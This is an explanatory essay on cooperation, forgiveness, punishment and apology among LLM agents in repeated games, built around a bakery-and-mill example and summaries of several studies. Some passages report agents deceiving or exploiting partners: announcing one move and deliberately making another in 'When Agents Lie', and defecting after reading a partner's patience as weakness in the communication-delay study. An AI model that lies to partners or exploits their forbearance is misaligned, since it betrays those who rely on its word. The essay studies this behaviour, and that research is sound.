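The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, so its grim-trigger threshold was 0.5, far below 0.99. In the public goods game, three players had one point each, and contributions grew by 50%. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. Both received the lower claim, and the player who made it also took 2 points from the other, so cooperating meant claiming 5. The trust game gave each player 10 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection.

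The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves with 2 rounds of history and with 80, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
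| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as cursed, meaning that a longer history reduced cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most striking fall was GPT-OSS-20B's, from 92.1% to 20.6%. But models usually cooperated less with no history than with a short one. With no history, most cooperated less than 10% of the time in the public goods and trust games, as one would expect when agents can't reciprocate.

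Five of the seven models cooperated almost perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma at every history length from 1 to 80 rounds. This doesn't show that they resisted the curse, because the experiment added no accidental errors, and if neither copy ever defects, an 80-round transcript contains nothing to forgive. The curse appeared where models were already defecting some of the time, and a longer history kept more of those defections visible. A better test of forgiveness would insert one defection into a cooperative game and vary how long it stays visible.

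In mixed pairs in the trust game, one agent saw 2 rounds of history and its partner saw 80. The agent with the longer history cooperated less for all five models tested. With Llama-4-Scout, the short-history agent cooperated 32% of the time and the long-history agent 4%. In the public goods game, a lone GPT-OSS-20B agent with the short history contributed 38% of the time while its two partners contributed 5%, and it earned about a third of a point less per round. However, Llama-4-Scout groups that mixed long and short histories contributed more than groups in which every agent had a short one.

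### What causes the decline

A longer history also makes the prompt longer, and models sometimes handle long prompts badly. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of the trust game in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, and Gemma's from 9.5% to 84%. GPT-OSS-20B's rose only from 3.4% to 36.3%. Both versions of the prompt contained the same number of rounds, so the content of the record must account for most of the decline.

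The invented history also did more than hide old defections, because Llama-3.3-70B had cooperated only 51% of the time with just 2 real rounds and no invented ones. A long record of good behaviour can evidently support cooperation, but a false record isn't a remedy, because an agent that believes its partner has always been honest is easy to cheat.

Liu and colleagues also searched 378,000 pieces of written reasoning for words about trust and risk. As the history grew, GPT-OSS-20B used 57% fewer cooperative words, while its use of defensive words fell only slightly. In the combinations that avoided the curse, models used more forward-looking language. This fits the idea that agents stop planning for future cooperation, but it doesn't show whether that happens before or after cooperation declines, because agents that are cooperating will naturally write more about mutual benefit.

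Removing the written reasoning gave stronger but less consistent results, so it is not a reliable way to make agents forgiving. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of trust-game moves when it reasoned and in 100% when it gave only its move. Qwen's cooperation in the traveler's dilemma rose from 8% to 85%. These were the games in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets models list past defections and justify retaliating. But without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 96.8% to 25.3%, and Gemma, which had contributed 53% of the time in the public goods game, stopped contributing altogether.

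In the last test, Liu and colleagues changed how a model reasoned by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 1,751 of the most forward-looking passages of reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. Cooperation also rose in the three games the model had not been trained on, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. At some history lengths, cooperation still collapsed in up to a quarter of the traveler's dilemma runs. The model's scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding barely changed.

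The researchers selected passages for their reasoning, not for the move that followed, but 98% of the passages still ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to look ahead, or simply to cooperate. Games against copies of itself can't show which, because both produce nearly perfect cooperation. Pairing it with an opponent that always defects would distinguish them. A model that looks ahead should soon stop cooperating, while one that has learned only to cooperate would keep cooperating and losing.

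All seven models are open and much weaker than the best models available at the end of 2026, so the rates in the table are not forecasts for current agents. Larger size did not reliably protect models in the study. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest, fell from 75% to 4% in the public goods game.

### What an agent should remember

A designer could show an agent only the last two or three rounds, so that old defections are forgiven automatically as they drop out of the window. CAPRI shows that three rounds can be enough to punish a cheat and accept a deserved punishment. But a short window hides how often a partner defects. If a mill cheats in one week out of ten, a two-week window shows no bad deliveries 81% of the time. For an honest mill that makes a mistake in one week out of a hundred, the figure is 98%. The difference is easier to see over 80 weeks, when the first mill would send about eight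 bad deliveries and the second about one.

A full transcript contains this information, but the models in the study often used it badly. After a long run of defections in the trust game, Gemma reasoned that "no change in strategy is warranted" and stopped trying to restore cooperation. With only two rounds of history, it had been willing to cooperate first to break the pattern. More information about strangers can also reduce cooperation (see the section on reputation).

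A summary could keep the useful part of a long record in a few words, such as "79 of 80 deliveries met the grade, and the last fault was 30 weeks ago". But a summary such as "This supplier has cheated us before" would preserve the grudge and omit the evidence that the supplier is reliable. Liu and colleagues propose summaries and selective forgetting as future work but did not test them.

Counting events with ordinary software would avoid that problem, and some classic strategies already do this kind of counting. Omega tit for tat, which came second in the later repetition of Axelrod's tournament, plays tit for tat while keeping two running scores. It uses one to detect the alternating cycle, which it breaks with a cooperative move, and the other to detect partners that behave randomly or keep exploiting it, after which it defects permanently. Gradual tit for tat counts its partner's defections,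 punishes each new one for longer than the last, and then cooperates twice to let cooperation resume.

A language model could also choose the rule and leave the weekly moves to software. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), models wrote strategies in plain language, the researchers converted these into programs, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, some with a 10% chance of error on each move. Such a program applies the same rule in every round, however many past defections are in the log. The principal can also test it against cheats and accidental errors before the first order, which is much harder with an agent that rereads its transcript and decides afresh each week.

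## Telling a failed partner from an accident or a delay

The mill's delivery record lists every bad load it has sent, but not the reasons. The forgiving strategies in the previous section mostly respond to each defection by a fixed rule, whatever the cause. An agent that can estimate the likely cause can overlook an accident entirely, stop dealing with a cheat, or wait for a partner that is merely slow, though it will sometimes guess wrong.

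### How much one bad delivery proves

Suppose the bakery's agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the mill has turned hostile. A hostile mill would send bad flour 80% of the time, and an honest one would send it by mistake 5% of the time. Then a bad load arrives. Out of 1,000 such mills, 100 are hostile and 80 of those send bad flour, while 900 are honest and 45 of those do. So 80 of the 125 bad loads come from hostile mills, and the probability of hostility is now 64%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the same answer:

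0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

A second bad load raises the probability of hostility to about 97%. If the next load is good instead, the probability falls to 27%, and another good one brings it to 7%. Each bad load multiplies the odds of hostility by 0.8/0.05 = 16, and each good one divides them by 0.95/0.2 = 4.75. Nearly two good loads are needed to cancel a bad one, so an agent that loses confidence in its partner faster than it regains it isn't necessarily holding a grudge.

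The result depends on the starting estimate. If the agent had started at 1%, two bad loads would raise its estimate of hostility only to 72%. The 97% figure also assumes that an honest mill's mistakes are independent. If a faulty scale tends to stay faulty, an honest mill that has sent one bad load might have a 50% chance of sending another. The second load then multiplies the odds of hostility by only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the probability after both loads is 74%.

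An unhappy partner can also look like a dishonest one. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) models partners that have both a type and a current stance. A reciprocator cooperates 90% of the time when trusting, 70% when neutral and 30% when hostile. An exploiter cooperates 70%, 35% and 10% of the time in the same stances. An agent should try to win back a hostile reciprocator (30%) and get away from a neutral exploiter (35%), but it would need hundreds of rounds to tell them apart. If good treatment made both trusting, the gap between 90% and 70% would show within a few dozen rounds. The simulated agent knows these percentages in advance, while a real one would have to estimate them.

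### False alarms and missed betrayals

The bakery's agent can react to the first bad load or wait for more evidence. With the same error rates, three possible rules perform as follows.

| Cooperation ends after | Honest mill wrongly condemned within a year | Average weeks to catch a hostile mill |
|---|---|---|
| One bad load | 93% | 1.25 |
| Two in a row | 12% | 2.8 |
| Three in a row | 0.6% | 4.8 |

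The best rule depends on what each mistake costs. At δ = 0.9, cooperation in the flour trade is worth trying if the partner has at least a 1 in 17 chance of being a cooperator. After one bad load the chance is still 36%, so the bakery should go on paying in full. After two it is about 3%, and the bakery should stop. In the ruined-bread case, where a cheap blend costs the bakery 15, the required chance is 50%, so a single bad load is reason enough to stop. (Both thresholds treat a hostile mill as one that always defects, which slightly overstates the danger.)

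Waiting also makes cheating more attractive. If a mill can collect 5 for m weeks before the bakery reacts, the grim-trigger condition becomes δ^m ≥ 0.5. To deter cheating, the continuation probability δ must be at least 0.5 when the bakery reacts after one week, 0.71 after two and 0.84 after four.

### Punishing bad luck

Sometimes an agent can't see its partner's action, only a result that the action influenced. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses this problem for a cartel, a group of firms that restrict their output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak. In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then restrict their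 output again.

In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this, so they all know that each low price came from weak demand. They punish one another anyway, because otherwise any firm could overproduce and blame demand, and restraint would no longer be worthwhile.

The flour trade can illustrate the cost. Suppose the bakery can't test flour, and both agents see only whether the bread turns out well. Bread fails one week in ten with good flour and seven weeks in ten with the cheap blend. After a failure, both sides defect for K weeks and then start afresh. Cheating once gains the mill 2 and raises the chance of a punishment by 60 percentage points. At δ = 0.9, honesty pays if

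0.9 × 0.6 × L ≥ 2,

where L is what a punishment costs the mill. L must therefore be at least 3.7. If V is the value of the trade in a normal week, then V = 30 − 0.9L and L = (1 − 0.9^K)(V − 10). Two weeks of punishment cost the mill 3.2 and three weeks cost it 4.4, so the pair needs three. V is then about 26.1, compared with 30 if the bakery could see the mill's choice. Both sides lose the difference even though neither ever cheats.

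This is a problem for an agent that makes a new decision each week by reasoning about its partner. After a bad batch, it may correctly conclude that the mill was honest and decide to forgive, but a mill that can predict this has an incentive to cheat. So the agent needs to commit to the punishment in advance. Both agents also need to see the same signal, or they will disagree about when a punishment has begun.

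The economist David Pearce, quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that punishing more often but less severely usually loses efficiency, because reacting to a wider range of bad results separates good behaviour from bad less well. Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their model. Porter's estimates for that industry imply about one price war a year, lasting around ten weeks.

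### Tasks with no labelled "defect" move

In the flour game, every move is plainly cooperation or defection. When agents share a warehouse or a codebase, cooperation takes a long series of choices, and none of them is labeled "defect". Two researchers at Facebook proposed two ways to detect defection in such tasks.

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built an agent that compares its partner's moves with those of a cooperative policy. They first trained a cooperative policy to maximise both players' combined reward and a selfish policy to maximise only the agent's own. When the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent repeatedly simulates what would follow from the partner's actual move and from the cooperative one. It takes the difference in the partner's average reward as the partner's gain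 from deviating and adds this to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then cooperates again. A high threshold makes simulation errors less likely to trigger punishment, but it also lets small gains from defection go unpunished.

In the test game Coins, a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. When two of these agents played each other, they scored 63 each, close to the 68 scored by unconditional cooperators, while selfish agents scored 2. A grim-trigger agent playing a copy of itself also scored 2. It counted any move other than the predicted one as a defection, but two cooperative players can take different routes to the same coin, so an unexpected move is not in itself evidence of defection.

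That method works only if the agent can see its partner's moves and simulate the game. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes an agent that needs only its own rewards during play. It cooperates while its total reward stays above a threshold set between the totals it would expect with a cooperator and with a defector. If the bakery expects 3 a week from an honest mill and 0 from a cheating one, and sets its leniency at 10%, the threshold is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 a week. In a fishing game where neither player could see the other's side of the lake, these agents cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

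Judging a partner by results is slow when harm is rare but large. In one version of the video game Pong, a player who scored gained 1 and the opponent lost 2. In a riskier version, the opponent lost 20, but only one time in ten. The average harm was the same, yet over 1,000 time steps a partner of the results-based agent now did better by defecting than by cooperating. A partner of the agent that simulated consequences still did better by cooperating. A supplier that skips safety tests poses the same problem, since nothing goes wrong until a contaminated batch arrives.

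Newer methods learn what counts as a defection or estimate what the partner intended. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would reduce its own reward the most. The agent treats an action as a defection if the network gives it a higher probability than an equal split would, such as more than 20% when there are five possible actions. This method needs no cooperative policy, but it detects harm rather than intent, so it could count a partner as a defector for helping the whole group at this agent's expense.

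*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) treats a partner's intention as a hidden state that the agent estimates from noisy moves, much as the bakery did above. The agent also makes some of its moves to gain information. Standard reinforcement-learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma take only the executed moves as input, so they cannot represent a partner that meant to cooperate but slipped, and they retaliate too much.

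### Paying to check a partner

The bakery could also inspect the flour before baking, but inspection costs money. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures an agent's trust in a partner with a good record by how little the agent pays to check that partner.

In Chen's game, four agents must escape from a room using a four-part password. Each knows one part, which is the answer to a simple arithmetic problem. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see and solve another agent's problem, or volunteer a full password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates a random agent. Agents that escape keep their unspent coins. Three agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that made it right or wrong in chosen games. Nobody told the others when D was wrong, so they had to infer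 it from conflicts over D's part of the password or from a volunteer's death.

Some models are more cautious than others to begin with, so Chen compared each one with a memoryless version of itself, which reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game and the share aimed at D, counting only games in which D was right.

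| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks after D failed in game 1 | Share aimed at D, no memory → after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% → 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% → 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% → 22% |

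When partner D was always right, the four more capable models reduced their checks by roughly 60% to 85%, GPT-5.4-mini by 41%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash by only 8%. When D failed once, in the first game, GPT-5.1 lost much of this reduction and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost all of it. Sonnet still checked no more than it did when D was always right.

The models also differed in which agents they checked. After one failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D, while the two Claude models spread theirs across the team, including agents that had never been wrong. But after failures in both of the first two games, Opus directed 53% of its checks at D, and Sonnet 57%. The Claude models may need more evidence before they focus on one agent.

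Trust recovered more slowly than it first grew. A partner with a clean record earned fewer checks within a few games, but after a failure, most models' checking had not fully eased by the end of the 11-game run. Timing also mattered. When D failed in games 1 and 5 instead of games 1 and 2, it received only 37% of Opus's checks and 24% of Sonnet's. Even a perfectly rational agent would show some of this gap, because an error in game 2 raises suspicion three games earlier than one in game 5. But Chen reports that even after game 5, when both records contained the same number of failures, suspicion stayed higher if the failures had come together.

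However, when D failed in games 4 and 5, after three reliable games, Opus directed 27% of its checks at D, a smaller share than when D's failures were separated. Clustering the failures also barely changed the total number of checks (2.2 or 2.3 a game for Opus), so it mainly affected whom the models checked.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results suggest that too much checking can be harmful. In the games with an unreliable D, it checked three times as often as GPT-5.1 and volunteered half as often. Its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of their deaths came from random elimination because nobody had volunteered. Flash earned the fewest coins in every condition and GPT-5.1 the most. However, Chen's game is designed to make hesitation deadly, and a weak model might both check too much and hesitate for other reasons. More checking could be worthwhile where a day's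 delay does little harm.

Between those extremes, the best policy depended on the partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 when D was perfect (3.79 coins to 3.80), but when D failed twice early on, Gemini earned 1.92 and Sonnet earned 2.71. Small differences between these averages mean little, because they come from five runs with a perfect partner and up to ten for each pattern of failures.

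### Broken promises

Agents that talk to each other provide more evidence, because a partner can compare their announcements with their actions. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced a move and then chose its actual move. The table shows how often the actual move differed from the announced one when all five agents ran on the same model.

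| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma (splitting a restaurant bill) | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar (worth visiting only if few go) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons (sharing a fishery) | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (one player must pay) | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link (lowest effort sets the reward) | 15% | 0% | 25% |

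Most of these broken promises appear deliberate, judging by the private plans. In the conditions with the most broken promises, the plans already described more than 90% of the breaks. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where it planned only 4.5% of its breaks. It usually announced the move it intended to make, then made a different one. A partner can't see the plan, so it can't tell a lie from a change of mind. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

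An agent can break its promises and still cooperate. In the diner's dilemma, each agent earns 3 if everyone orders a cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders an expensive one. The Llama agents typically announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, so they broke nearly every promise and still earned 2.99 each. The GPT-5.2 agents all ordered expensive dishes and earned 2. Keeping promises also doesn't guarantee cooperation. The Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and far fewer afterwards, but they kept ordering expensive dishes and still earned 2. An agent that only counted lies would trust the Claude group more than the Llama group, even though the Llama group cooperated and the Claude group didn't.

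Some agents in mixed groups earned much less than others. When one Llama agent played the diner's dilemma with four Claude agents and announced first, it averaged 0.02 a round and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other models treat them as cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. Behavior in the all-Llama groups is evidence against this explanation, because agents there ordered cheap dishes after hearing the others announce expensive ones. The payoffs would be the same if Claude always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time, whatever the cause.

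Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in one game and broke most of its promises in another, so a supplier's good record on one kind of contract is weak evidence about how it will behave on another.

### Late reactions

If the bakery doesn't retaliate after a bad load, the mill may think the bakery has forgiven it, even though the complaint is still on its way. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had pairs of agents play a 60-second prisoner's dilemma with the flour payoffs, choosing a move every second. When an agent changed its move, the change took effect and became visible to its partner only after a fixed delay. The prompt stated the delay and told each agent to maximise its own reward. The researchers ran ten trials at each delay with GPT-5-mini and with Claude Sonnet 4.

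Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, dropped substantially at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Mutual defection hardly changed, so the difference came from one agent exploiting the other. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent noted that its partner had not retaliated, took this for "patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation", and defected.

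Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the fall to the weaker threat of retaliation, which fits the δ^m formula above. They attribute the recovery to slower cycles of revenge, since each act of retaliation takes longer to provoke the next. A simple simulation reproduced the U shape with agents that usually played tit for tat and the rest of the time defected more often as the delay grew.

However, the recovery may partly reflect the set-up. Agents saw only the last 15 seconds of changes, so with a 20-second delay they could no longer see an offence by the time the retaliation took effect. Every agent also had the same assigned personality, which was highly agreeable, careless and anxious. The result is better evidence that moderate delays encourage exploitation than that long delays are safe.

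### What silence can mean

A partner that hasn't answered may be refusing, working slowly or no longer running. Suppose the bakery sends an order, and there is a 95% chance that the mill's agent is working normally, a 3% chance that it has crashed and a 2% chance that it has decided to stop dealing without saying so. A working agent takes more than an hour to reply 20% of the time and more than a day 1% of the time. After an hour of silence, the chance that the agent is just slow is 79%. After a day, that chance falls to 16%, while the chance of a crash is 50% and the chance of refusal is 34%.

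Waiting longer would eventually rule out slowness, but the odds of a crash rather than a refusal would stay at 3 to 2, because both produce unbroken silence. Those odds would shift towards refusal only if the bakery knew that the mill's staff normally restart a crashed agent within, say, two days.

A timeout is a limit on how long an agent waits before acting. With a short limit, the bakery treats slow partners as failed ones, while a long limit may leave forty shops without bread. When time runs out, the bakery still doesn't know what has happened to the mill, so it should choose a response that it won't regret under any of the three explanations. For example, it could buy one week's flour elsewhere without accusing the mill or cancelling the contract. It should also resend the order in case the network lost it, using the same order number so that the mill doesn't ship twice.

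Status messages can narrow the possibilities. Many computer systems send a "heartbeat", a short automatic message at regular intervals. If the mill's heartbeats continue, its server is running and the connection works. But a separate program may be sending them, so the agent that handles orders could still have frozen or be ignoring the bakery. If the heartbeats stop, either the server or the network may have failed.

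A message such as "order received, shipping Thursday" is more useful, because it proves that the order arrived and gives the bakery a date to check. But a mill that doesn't intend to ship can send the same message to gain time. Evidence from a third party is harder for the mill to fake, such as a carrier's confirmation that it has collected the flour or a hosting company's notice of an outage. An explicit refusal settles the matter most simply, and the section on leaving a partner covers when an agent should have to give one.

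## Repairing cooperation after a breach

After a bad load, the two agents can rely on a forgiving strategy to restore cooperation, or they can discuss what happened and try to put it right. A full repair has five steps, and the bakery's agent learns something different from each.

| Step | What the mill's agent does | What the bakery's agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging | Confirms that Monday's load was below grade | Both sides agree about who owes whom |
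| Attributing | Names the cause and sends the stock log | Whether the fault is likely to recur |
| Compensating | Pays for the spoiled bread | The mill probably values future trade more than the payment |
| Resuming at limited stakes | Fills a small order properly | Whether the remedy works, at little risk |
| Restoring full cooperation | Fills full orders again | Little that is new, but the mill learns that repair pays |

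When the mill misreads an honest payment, acknowledgment can resolve the resulting quarrel, which contrite tit for tat and CAPRI cannot do. If the bakery sends the bank's receipt and the mill admits its error, the quarrel can end after one cheap load. The bakery loses 3 on that load and the mill gains 2, so together they lose only 1.

The agents need to identify the cause of a breach to know what repair requires besides compensation. If a faulty scale caused a bad load, compensation won't prevent another, so the mill must also fix the scale. An explanation is as easy to invent as an apology, so the agents need the stock log to check it.

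The bakery can then start with small orders and build up from there, as it would with a new partner. Trust may return slowly, as it did in Chen's password game, where most models were still checking more than usual several games after a failure. But the simulation in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* assumes that low stakes make a partner less trusting. If real partners react the same way, months of tiny orders could damage the relationship the bakery is trying to restore.

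### What an apology should cost

In the previous section's example, one bad load raised the probability that the mill was hostile from 10% to 64%. An apology leaves that figure at 64% if hostile mills apologise as often as honest ones, but compensation lowers it to 15% if hostile mills pay it only a tenth as often.

Suppose the bakery resumes honest trade only after the mill pays an amount γ for each breach. A mill that cheats every week and pays every time earns 5 − γ a week, while an honest one earns 3, so cheating is less profitable than honesty if γ is above 2. A mill that intends to cheat whatever happens will still pay up to 4, because forgiveness lets it earn 5 that week instead of 1. At δ = 0.9, a mill that intends to be honest will pay up to 20, because restored trade is worth 30 and mutual defection is worth 10. A payment between 4 and 20 therefore also separates the two kinds of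 mill, because only the one that intends to be honest will make it.

In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) modelled evolving populations of 100 players who could agree in advance to cooperate for a whole game. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 2, and a player who broke the agreement owed its partner 4. Without apologies, the most successful players cooperated until someone broke the agreement, even by mistake, and then usually defected for the rest of the game.

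The model then let a player who had defected keep the agreement alive by paying γ to the partner. Players who apologised for mistakes and forgave others did best when

c < γ < the penalty for breaking the agreement.

The cost of cooperating, c, is also what a player gains by cheating a cooperator, so it corresponds to the 2 in the flour trade. When γ was below c, players who repeatedly agreed, defected and apologised took over the population, and cooperation fell below the level that revenge alone had produced. The upper limit on γ was less strict. With 10% errors, apologetic players stayed ahead until γ reached about 7, well above the penalty of 4. A free apology had much the same effect as forgiving without one.

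Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also let players choose how large an apology to offer and how large an apology to demand. Demanding more than one would offer was always a bad strategy.

Apologies don't need to cost as much if fake ones sometimes fail. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models players who can partly tell real guilt from fake. In the flour trade, suppose a fake apology convinces the bakery with probability p, and otherwise the bakery defects for good. A mill that cheats and apologises every week then does no better than an honest mill if each apology costs at least the following amount.

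| Chance that a fake apology works (p) | Minimum cost at δ = 0.75 | Minimum cost at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0 |

A longer relationship lowers the cost because a mill that the bakery catches has more to lose. Rosenstock and O'Connor found the same pattern with different payoffs. In a game where the payoff for mutual cooperation was 2 a round, they found that honest apology was most likely to evolve at a cost of 0.4 when fake apologies worked 95% of the time, and at a cost of 0.2 when they worked 90% of the time. When fakes worked less often than that, any cost made honest apology less likely to evolve. AI agents can't read guilt in each other's faces, but a log that the mill can't alter would also make apologies harder to fake.

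*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) lists three ways to make an apology costly: accepting punishment, punishing oneself and paying the victim. A mill that throws away 3 shows as much about its intentions as one that pays 3 to the bakery. But the bakery has no reason to insist that the mill throw money away, which matters if the two can renegotiate.

### The temptation to skip the punishment

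Suppose both agents play grim trigger at δ = 0.9 and the mill cheats. Each can then expect 10 if they carry out the threat, or 30 if they agree to overlook the breach. The bakery's agent might reasonably propose forgetting it "just this once", as Farrell and Maskin (1989) put it in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*. But a mill that expects this proposal earns 5 + 27 = 32 by cheating, compared with 30 for honesty, and it can expect the same proposal next time. Grim trigger is subgame perfect, so neither side gains by abandoning the punishment alone, but they can still agree to abandon it together.

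Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, proposed a stricter test. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players to a point where both would prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. Grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer the cooperative part to the punishment. The test doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a plan of constant mutual defection has no better part to switch to and therefore passes.

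A punishment passes if the victim gains from it. The mill could ship full-grade flour for one week while the bakery makes a false deduction, and then both return to honest trade. Or the mill could pay the bakery 3, the cost of the bad load. The table shows what each side can expect from the week after the breach.

| Response to the mill's cheating | Mill expects | Bakery expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect from then on | 10 | 10 |
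| Both overlook it | 30 | 30 |
| Mill accepts one false deduction | 27 | 32 |
| Mill pays 3 in compensation | 27 | 33 |

The bakery now prefers punishing the mill to overlooking the breach, so it has no reason to propose forgetting it. With either penalty, a mill that cheats expects 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, slightly less than the 30 from honesty. The mill also has a reason to accept the penalty, because if it refuses, the bakery defects that week and demands the same penalty again, which leaves the mill with 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3 instead of 27.

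Contrite tit for tat and CAPRI already use the one-week version, which deters cheating when δ is at least two-thirds. A two-week version does so from about 0.58. In *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), van Damme proved that, with suitable punishments, cooperation survives renegotiation for exactly the same values of δ as it does without renegotiation, which in the flour trade means 0.5 and above. Early notes for Farrell and Maskin's paper had claimed that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would not survive renegotiation.

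Other games leave less room for such penalties. Farrell and Maskin analysed two firms that could share a monopoly's profit but are tempted to undercut each other's prices. For full collusion to survive renegotiation, each firm must receive almost a third of the profit. (In *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (2019), Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found a mistake in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general theorem and corrected it by slightly tightening the conditions. The flour calculation doesn't depend on that proof.)

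Cash compensation leaves the pair better off than the week of false deductions. Their combined total is 59 with the deduction and 60 with the payment, so agents that can pay each other would both gain by replacing a deduction with a payment of 2.5. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013), which studies repeated games with payments, points out that the result can depend on whether the parties can renegotiate before a payment, before the next move, or both.

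Another solution is to deter proposals to skip a punishment by penalising whoever makes one and rewarding the player who refuses it. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* shows how this can work when a player may propose a new plan at the end of each period. The refuser must give up an immediate gain, so compensation seems simpler for two businesses. Proposals to skip punishment are an especially relevant problem for language-model agents, which can suggest a fresh start after every breach with almost no effort.

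### Apologies by language models

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that apologise go on to cooperate. The study collected 8,640 records from four commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3). Each model was paired with a copy of itself. The prompt told both agents how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. After seeing each other's messages, both chose their next move. The earlier round was invented and no later one followed, so the study measures responses to constructed scenarios, not whether a continuing relationship recovers.

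In 8,160 of the records, apologies carried no penalty. In the other 480, an agent could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. The next table covers scenarios in which the apologising agent had exploited a cooperative partner.

| Model | Free apology: apologiser cooperates next | Free apology: partner cooperates next | Apologies with compensation | With compensation: apologiser cooperates next | With compensation: partner cooperates next |
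|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

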